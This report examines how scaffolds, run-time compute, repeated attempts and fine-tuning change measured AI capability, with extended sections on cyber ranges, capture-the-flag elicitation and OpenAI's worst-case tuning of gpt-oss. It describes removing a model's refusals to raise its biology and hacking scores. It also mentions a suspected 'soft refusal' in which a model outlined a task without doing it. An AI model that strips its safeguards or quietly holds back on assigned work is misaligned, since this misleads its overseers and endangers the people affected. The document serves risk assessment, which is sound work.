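The largest recent effect of a scaffold comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with ARC Prize's standard scaffold. The same model scored 99.9% on the same games with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to a model at any moment.

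In the standard scaffold, Astra can carry only its written notes from one move to the next. The other scaffold also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Score, standard scaffold | Score, OpenAI's context management | Approximate cost, standard scaffold | Approximate cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
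| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The better results also cost less at every setting, because the model didn't have to work out the same game repeatedly. Raising the reasoning setting made a large difference in the standard scaffold and almost none in the other.

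OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Correcting both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

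ARC Prize chose a plain scaffold that is the same for everyone because it shows which model performs better without help from its maker. It now publishes results from other scaffolds too, and mixing the two kinds of result leads to mistakes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different scaffold, with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. When both models use the standard scaffold, Astra leads by about 55 points. The change of scaffold accounts for the other 37 points of the 92-point gap.

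The 37-point gain is far larger than the one Liu and Han found for coding, but it didn't require a large budget. OpenAI got its earlier gain by turning on two settings it already used in its own products. A holder running K3 on its own machines can do much the same, since the model's reasoning is text that the holder's software can save and feed back. But the hospital might not know that its scaffold was discarding anything. Its staff would take a low score as a sign of a weak model, as many readers did with Sol's score.

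### Do current models have large unused abilities?

Some researchers believe that today's models could do much more than anyone has yet got them to do. People kept finding new uses for GPT-3 long after its release, which gives this view some support. Davidson and colleagues expected that better techniques might make GPT-4 or Llama 2 significantly more capable in certain areas with only minor changes to the model. Competition may add to the untapped capability, because developers move on to the next model before they have fully explored the last one. If these researchers are right, a test done today can badly understate what a patient and well-funded holder will achieve with the same weights in three years.

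The counterargument is that developers have since done much of the exploring themselves through heavy spending on reinforcement learning, which leaves less for anyone else to elicit on the tasks it covers. Current models also fail in ways that look like shallow understanding, such as writing a fix that ignores how the rest of a program works, and better scaffolding doesn't supply that understanding. When a model completes one difficult task only because an expert wrote it a long prompt, some of the intelligence in the result is the expert's.

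One way to judge between the two positions is to ask whether last year's best model, with everything people have learned about elicitation since, could match this year's. In late 2024 it roughly could on software repair, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of agents across generations. Now it probably could not. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, reached 52.8% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 4.5 reached 76.8% in the same scaffold. According to the survey, developers' own scaffolds give Claude and Gemini models an advantage of only 2 to 4 percentage points over the best open-source results.

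The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is less clear. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its free scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. If that holds up, better software alone allowed an older model to match Astra's best score. However, the scaffold's makers reported this result themselves, and it still needs to be tested independently on games they haven't seen.

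The evidence on both sides is easier to reconcile when tasks are separated by type. Scaffolds add little on tasks where a program can check the answer and developers have trained models heavily, especially code repair. They add more on long tasks where the model has to learn as it goes, because a scaffold with poor memory loses what the model has worked out. They also add a lot where the model can't do the task without a tool. A language model with no internet connection can't look up today's exchange rate, however much compute was used to train it, and Davidson and colleagues accept that their measure is meaningless in such cases.

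The effect of elicitation is least certain for work that is hard to grade. Tasks such as running a small business for a month or navigating an unfamiliar hospital booking system give developers few automatic rewards to train on. Models sometimes lose track of their plans in such work, which they seldom do when writing code, so they may have ability that goes unused. A cautious tester could assume that, with enough elicitation, a model would do as well on messy tasks as it already does on gradable tasks of similar difficulty. This gives a rough upper estimate, but nobody has shown how reliably skill carries over between the two kinds of task, and the estimate leaves out what a holder might gain from far more computing or repeated attempts.

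The Institute's own tests have this problem too. It admits in the appendix to its Trends Report that it may underestimate models' maximum ability, because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use as much run-time computing as it could, and doesn't always build a scaffold for the task. Small differences between ready-made scaffolds therefore don't show how much ability remains unused on tasks where few people have tried hard to elicit it.

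The hospital's search for flaws involves both kinds of work. Developers train models most for reading code and running tests, so for those tasks a free scaffold that suits K3 should do nearly as well as another general-purpose scaffold. That may not hold for following one patient's data through dozens of connected systems over several days. For that work, the hospital should first check whether its scaffold still has K3's first-day findings on the third day.

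## How much can be bought with more computing at run time?

Run-time computing depends more directly on money than anything else that goes into elicitation. The hospital may never get the security firm's files or staff, but it can rent more computing in an afternoon. A holder can use it for one long run, which gives the model time to explore and correct its mistakes, or start the same task many times and hope that one attempt succeeds.

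### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 60 attempts give 95%. When the chance per attempt, p, is small, a holder needs about 3/p attempts to reach 95%.

Scores on real tests rise more slowly than this, mainly because some tasks are much harder than others. If a model has a 5% chance per attempt on every task in a test of 100, 20 attempts at each will solve about 64 of them. But its average is also 5% if it has a 50% chance on ten tasks and no chance on the other ninety. Five attempts at each then solve nearly all of the ten, and further attempts solve none of the ninety. The formula applies only if attempts are independent. Across a test they aren't,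 because a failure is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones, which lowers the odds for the next attempt too.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the failure rate on each of 128 mathematics problems fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across the problems fell much more slowly, because a small share of them had tiny success rates and needed very many attempts. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), so ten attempts would leave 9% unsolved and about 100 would leave 1%. By comparison, on a single problem with a 50% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts cut the risk of failure to 0.1%.

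A model can solve many more problems when it is allowed repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software faults to repair. It fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250, at a time when the best system fixed 43% in one attempt. The team also tested the Pythia family of small research models on competitive programming problems, but those models solved none in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training.

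### Picking out the right answer

The 56% depended on test suites that could check each repair. Brown and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without such a check, having a small Llama 3 model write up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. The team then chose one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. A right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts will always lose a majority vote. At best, the same hundredfold increase raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4%.

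A verifier can also help during a run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 when they didn't. On terminal tasks and research mathematics, the feedback made no statistically significant difference to success. Someone with a new question can't get the larger gain seen on the exam, because nobody has the answer key.

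### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Mathematics is unusual in having a reliable way to check answers even to questions that nobody has answered before. A program can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that uses such checking on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at roughly $10,000 per solution, which they think may be modest for an important open problem.

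Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 and Astra solved five problems, so the average cost per solved problem rose to about $44,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
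| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. The successes covered five problems, compared with the 13 or so expected if every attempt had had the same chance. Ten were on two problems that Astra would probably have solved without any repeats. The extra spending made a difference on the other three, including problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931.

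The extra attempts weren't a controlled experiment, because Epoch AI varied the budgets and the agent's setup. A few failures also don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a problem with a one-in-three chance of being solved per attempt will remain unsolved after three attempts about 30% of the time. On the other hand, Astra's budget in the official run was larger than the rules intended. Epoch AI metered Astra's spending at an older model's prices, so the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405.

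The verifier used up part of the budget. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version of that proof took 1.2 million lines of code. Astra may have found good arguments that it couldn't translate into Lean within the budget.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which also counts outside solutions, listed 17 solved problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Without knowing what OpenAI spent, nobody can say how much of the increase came from spending and how much from a better model or method. But Astra had failed at least once on each of the twelve newly solved problems, so its failures at a few hundred dollars didn't mark the limit of what could be solved.

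### Longer runs

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that each doubling of the token budget for a single attempt added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on short security tasks. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a firm with ten times the hospital's budget per task would score about 18 points higher, and one with a hundred times the budget about 36 points higher. The advantage is large, but each further gain of 5.4 points requires doubling the budget again. The advantage also loses value as prices fall, because each time the price per token halves, the hospital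 can buy twice as many tokens for the same money.

AISI also runs longer tests on simulated computer networks, which it calls ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

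The steady gain per doubling comes from the short tasks and may not carry over to the ranges, where the steps form a chain and a model that can't get past one step can't use its remaining budget on the next. On the ranges, models generally complete more steps with more tokens until they get stuck, and better models get stuck later. In an April test with up to 100 million tokens per run, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI reported that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so these results probably overstate how well every model would do against a defended network.

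Stronger models also gain more from extra tokens. AISI estimated how long security tasks can be, measured by the time a human would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best recent models, and by less for older ones. Spending more money at run time therefore helps most when the holder already has a good model, and it is a poor substitute for having one.

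### What one budget buys

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares the prices of runs on its ranges. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. For $1,000, a holder could buy 11 runs on Opus 4.5, 21 on GLM-5.2 or 840 on DeepSeek. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, and a holder with its own machines would have different costs.

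The value of a run depends on the model. GLM-5.2 got about as far through "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.5, at roughly half the price. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. If DeepSeek V4-Pro has no chance of passing the step where it stalls, 840 runs are worth no more than one. But if it has a one in 200 chance on each run, 840 independent runs have a 98.5% chance of passing that step at least once. AISI's averages are based on ten runs, which would usually look the same in both cases.

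The cheap model saves money on work it can do. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Brown and colleagues found a similar saving in software repair in 2024. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. This comparison again assumes a test suite that can identify a good repair among the five attempts.

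A holder with little money can also save by stopping runs at the right time. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March study, proposes measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because almost every run ends too early. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Past that point, the money is better spent on a new run.

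### Which tasks repay the spending

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks with far larger compute budgets than usual. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together used the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Gain, in percentage points | Solved in one long run | Solved in at least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
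| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gain on software repair was low because most of the benefit had come before 16 million tokens, the upper end of what testers normally allow. At the price AISI gives for GLM-5.2, 16 million tokens cost about $7, which the hospital can pay as easily as the firm. The mathematics result is less certain because it is based on only twelve problems and the gain differed a lot between models.

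The apparent advantage of many short runs in the medical result depends on someone picking the best answer each time. When the models continued on their own, they often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A hospital using a model for medical advice would need a clinician to read all ten answers. Many short runs are also becoming less useful as models improve. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

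A richer holder therefore gains most on long tasks where the model makes real progress and a program can confirm success, such as breaking into a test network or proving a theorem in Lean. More attempts don't help when the model has no chance of success, and they help little when nobody can recognise the right answer or a small amount of computing already gets most of the benefit. For the hospital's search for security flaws, the best first step is to set up a running copy of the patient-records program so that K3 can test suspected flaws. After that, the firm's extra computing still gives it an advantage in finding the rare flaws that K3 finds once in hundreds of attempts.

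## What did a leading laboratory get out of its own open model?

The security firm in the hospital example combines a scaffold, long runs and further training on its own files. OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before publishing the weights, its researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It is the most direct published test of what experts with a large budget can add to an open model, because it compares the same model before and after their work.

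### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra post-training. To simulate this attacker, the team used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

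The budget is large compared with the cost of making the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the model, puts the training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Even $1 million would buy about a quarter as much computing as that run used. The seven-figure budget is the imagined attacker's, however, not the amount OpenAI spent on the experiment. Running the finished model costs far less because it fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital could run gpt-oss on its own premises but couldn't match the training.

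The team first removed the model's refusals without reducing its general abilities. It then used reinforcement learning to make two specialist versions. The team trained the biology version, with access to a web browser, on public question sets, data from outside experts, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes. It added the protocols because the model trailed human experts most at finding such mistakes.

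The team trained the cyber version in a command-line environment with security tools. It used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string. These came from high-school and college-level competitions and an uncategorised set. The team kept professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test, so the model couldn't score well by memorising the training challenges. The team also blocked websites that contained solutions.

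For comparison, the team tested o3, which was one of the strongest closed models at the time, and three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

### Biology: browsing helped more than specialist training

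Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the browser. Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an unofficial summary of the study, lists the scores at each stage.

| Version | Long questions on biological threats | Practical know-how | Mistakes in published protocols | Mistakes in unpublished protocols |
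|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the extra training | 0.0% | 68.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 62.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 66.9% | 75.4% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 71.5% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 72.0% | 76.9% | 39.2% | 32.2% |

The jump from 0 to 62.5% on the long questions is weak evidence of greater ability, because the original model scored zero by declining to answer. Removing the refusals also gives a well-resourced holder little advantage. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, and most legitimate users never ask such questions.

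Browsing then added 8.4 points on practical know-how and between 0.9 and 4.4 on the other tests. Any holder can get some of this gain, because OpenAI had taught gpt-oss to browse before release and published a basic browsing tool with it. The biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, but a holder would need a laboratory's data and equipment to do it.

Even those small gains may not have carried over to other biology questions. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biotechnology risks, the biology training raised one score by 0.3 points and lowered the other three by 0.6 to 1.8, according to Papernotes' figures. These differences may be noise, but they give no sign that the training made the model better at biology in general.

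On questions about mistakes in published protocols, a better model helped more than training did. The tuned gpt-oss scored 1.7 points above the original but 11 points below o3. Both models were well below OpenAI's expert baseline of 54%. They were about equal on practical know-how, though sources disagree about which was ahead. Wallace and colleagues put the tuned gpt-oss one point ahead, the model card puts o3 ahead, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card used the released one, which may explain the difference.

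Some holders could have had much of the tuned model's performance without tuning a model themselves. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found that they were already competitive with the tuned gpt-oss on biology tests. On the long questions, Qwen3 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 scored slightly higher than the tuned model, without browsing or extra training. The tuned model kept a lead on unpublished protocols, but the original gpt-oss had also led there. A holder that had paid for the biology training would have lost much of its advantage within weeks, as soon as others downloaded a newer model.

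Using more computing power at run time didn't help either. On the multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, taking a majority vote over more answers didn't raise the score.

### Hacking: almost no gain

The cyber version scored slightly higher than the original on professional capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. According to the model card, the cyber version scored three percentage points below o3. None of the models completed any of the five simulated networks unaided, although Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could complete all five.

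The result fell within the confidence intervals, so the training is unlikely to have produced a large improvement on challenges of this kind. Some of the intervals were several points wide, though, so the test could have missed a small one.

The two changes that had helped most in biology helped little on the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. The tuned version did not use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Its failures usually came from misjudging time limits, letting slow commands run on, misusing its tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

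Wallace and colleagues find this unsurprising, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent. METR had found something similar with GPT-4 in 2024, when OpenAI's post-training accounted for most of the improvement over the base model. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it. To do so, they would have had to give the same cyber training to an earlier, less finished version of gpt-oss and check whether it gained more.

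The team also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions written by a precursor of o3, and had the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could go. They used a version of the pass@k formula that allows for attempts that resemble one another:

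pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts, and a lower α means that each extra attempt adds less. For example, if a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, reaching 75% takes about 27 attempts when α is 1 and about 730 when α is 0.5. The team fitted this curve to the model's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

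That number is very rough. The model card describes 16 attempts at each challenge, and if the curve is based on the same runs, the estimate extrapolates to about 23 times as many attempts as were made. If more than a quarter of the challenges are out of the model's reach, no number of attempts will get it to 75%.

Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code in private, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The security firm searches a private copy of the patient-records program, so the only obstacles to trying 367 times are the cost and the work of checking the results.

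### Did OpenAI try hard enough?

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and weak results from the tuned versions supported releasing it. It did ask outsiders to check the method, and it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations that METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made.

METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six requests that METR considered most urgent. One of those requests led to the training data on mistakes in protocols. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It could also recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, which ruled out a long search for better methods. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how close the tuned model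 came to them.

The team lists several reasons why it may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. Its training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography challenges but no real, previously unknown software flaws. Its scaffolds were simple, although earlier research had found that agents do better when a scaffold tracks their progress and divides the work among several agents. More pretraining might also have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't supply. According to the model card, the capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability".

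These gaps matter for the comparison between the hospital and the firm because the firm's files of real flaws are the kind of data that OpenAI's training set lacked. The study shows that practice on a few hundred competition puzzles added little, but not what the firm's files would add.

OpenAI also didn't tune the rival open models, so their scores probably understate what a determined holder could get from them. It didn't ask a small team to improve gpt-oss on an ordinary budget either. It measured all the gains against the original model, and some of them, such as the gain from browsing, may be within a small team's reach. The study therefore doesn't show how far ahead a rich holder would be of a poor one that had also tried to improve the model.

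### Later models

Other developers don't always test their open models this way. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, which Meta first described in *CWM* (2025). Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it adjusted prompts and settings to get the best results but left malicious fine-tuning to future reports. The later *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats tests with such fine-tuning as necessary before an open release.

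In Meta's tests, each model had ten 15-minute attempts at each of 40 professional-level challenges, with only a command line and Python. Code World Model solved 10 challenges, gpt-oss solved 11, and the other two open models solved 10 and 7. Meta acknowledges that richer tools might have elicited more capability. A holder with modest means could repeat most of this work, so the results are a fair guide to what such a holder can expect, but they don't show what a large budget would add.

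Meta also noticed that gpt-oss sometimes outlined a strategy for a challenge without carrying it out, and suspected a "soft refusal". OpenAI had reported that the model never refused its cyber tasks, but it may not have counted such answers as refusals. Even so, soft refusals probably didn't lower the model's score much in OpenAI's tests. If they had, training the model to comply and to solve similar challenges should have raised its score by more.

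The best evidence on a newer model comes from a closed one, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026 as a specialist counterpart to its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave both models the same cyber rating, High, one level below Critical. According to The Next Web, the specialist was better than Sol at the narrow offensive task but worse at discovering vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the weaker result to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on the ExploitBench test with the standard 300 turns, and used fewer tokens, but the gap narrowed at 600 turns.

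This appears to repeat the gpt-oss result with a much stronger model, a year later. It is weaker evidence, because OpenAI may have designed the specialist model mainly to refuse less often, and because two models with the same rating can still differ substantially.

Less thoroughly trained models can gain more from further training. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small security model based on Llama 3.1, an older open model from Meta. Its developers fine-tuned it and then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning alone added 5.8, 6.0 and 9.7 percentage points on three security tests, and 36 and 45 points on two general tests that require combining facts from several texts. Some of the gains on the general tests may come from learning how to present an answer. The security tests also differ from OpenAI's, since they involve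 tasks such as classifying known weaknesses rather than breaking into anything. Still, a holder has more to gain from spending on training for a model like this than for gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 is now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level (OpenAI, 2026). A gain of a few points makes little difference to a model as far below a threshold as gpt-oss was in hacking, but it could take a stronger open model over the threshold.

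Tuning might also achieve more with a stronger model. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed its time and tools badly, security training couldn't help much until that improved. Newer models can already work through long attacks on simulated networks, so a lack of specialist knowledge may now limit them more often. GPT-5.6-Cyber's mixed results give this idea little support so far. Testing it on K3 would require training the model on a large collection of real flaws, like the firm's, and then checking whether it found more flaws in programs outside its training data.

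## How far can a small team with a small budget get?

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, while a Princeton-led team measured what less than $36 of computing could add. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges. They allowed themselves eight GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and no outside help, including knowledge from stronger models or human experts.

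### What $36 bought

The team tested the agent on 36 challenges from InterCode-CTF, a set taken from a competition for high-school students. In a single attempt, the agent solved 58% of them on average. Using the eight GPU-hours raised that by more than 40% in relative terms, to 81% or more. The GPU time cost about a dollar per challenge.

Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of improvement: more attempts, longer attempts, a rewritten prompt after each failure, further training on the model's own successes, and a redesigned scaffold. The same Qwen model rewrote the prompts and redesigned the scaffold. Rewriting the prompt after each failure helped most, but most of the benefit came from trying again. A single attempt left 15 or 16 challenges unsolved. Ten attempts reduced that to an average of 7.0 with the original prompt and 6.7 with rewritten prompts.

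Repeated attempts work only if the agent can start again from the same point. An attacker who has a copy of a program can restore it after every failure. But a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, so the agent effectively gets one attempt. The attacker can then improve the result only by making that attempt longer or preparing for it better. Longer attempts stopped helping after 40 rounds of commands and replies.

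Preparation used much of the budget because the agent had to practise on similar challenges first. Training the model on 33 of its own successful runs took 7.1 GPU-hours, including the final test, and each redesign of the scaffold took about two GPU-hours. By Wei and colleagues' count, a redesigned scaffold reduced the number of challenges the agent failed to solve in a single attempt from 16.2 to 13.2, which raised its success rate by about 8 percentage points. They report that training also improved results on the test challenges, but by their own count failures rose slightly after training, from 16.2 to 16.8, so the benefit of training is doubtful.

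The same money would probably have bought less on harder challenges. In a typical run, the agent failed 37 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, which come from four hacking competitions, and about 193 of 200 from a competition run by New York University. With 30 rounds per run instead of 10, it solved fewer than two more of the 200. A newer model would start from a higher level, but the "more than 40%" was measured on an easy test on which the model could already do more than half the work.

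### What a few weeks of engineering can add

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had already worked on the same benchmark. Its paper *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported a 95% success rate, compared with 29%, 40% and 72% in earlier publications.

Not all of that difference comes from better elicitation. The 29% was for Google's Gemini 1.0 and the 40% for GPT-4, both older than the models Palisade used in its best agent. Palisade also allowed five attempts and left out 15 of the 100 tasks, most of them because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. If the system that scored 72% had failed all 15, it would have scored 85% on the rest. The models may also have seen some answers in training, since Palisade's agent occasionally submitted the flag from an unrelated task.

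Results for a single model are more informative. With its original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in up to ten attempts. It solved 79 in up to five attempts after elicitation that *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes as taking five weeks.

Palisade made ordinary changes. It had the model reason before each command and stop once to plan, gave it more turns and tools, and made it write its commands in a fixed format. Removing only the fixed format cut the number of tasks Palisade's best agent solved from 81 to 73. A more elaborate method that explored several approaches in parallel did no better. A small team could make these changes if someone read the failed runs and noticed what had gone wrong.

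In March 2025 Palisade invited others to try, running an AI track in two competitions with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking challenges, and offering $7,500 in prizes. The best AI entries ranked 20th of 403 registered teams in *AI vs. Humans* and 859th of 8,129 in *Cyber Apocalypse*, which Petrov and Volkov report as the top 5% and the top 10%. These percentages count every registered team, including many that solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the same entries were in the top 13% and the top 21%.

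| Agent | Work put into it | *AI vs. Humans* (20 challenges) | *Cyber Apocalypse* (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, from a security start-up | About 500 developer-hours | 19 solved, 20th | 20 solved, 859th |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | Ready-made product with a prompt for such challenges | 19 solved, 21st | 5 solved, 2,496th |
| Imperturbable, from an individual | 17 developer-hours | 19 solved, 33rd | Did not enter |
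| Palisade's own agent from 2024 | About five weeks | 14 solved, 66th | 2 solved, 3,199th |

In the smaller competition, 500 hours of work gained almost nothing over a product that anyone could buy. Entrants could solve all of its challenges on their own machines, and a score of 19 out of 20 left little room to improve. The larger competition was harder, and about two thirds of its challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade hadn't built its scaffold to do. CAI solved four times as many challenges as Claude Code, but the difference is partly due to this one missing feature, which Palisade could have added if it had known the feature would be needed.

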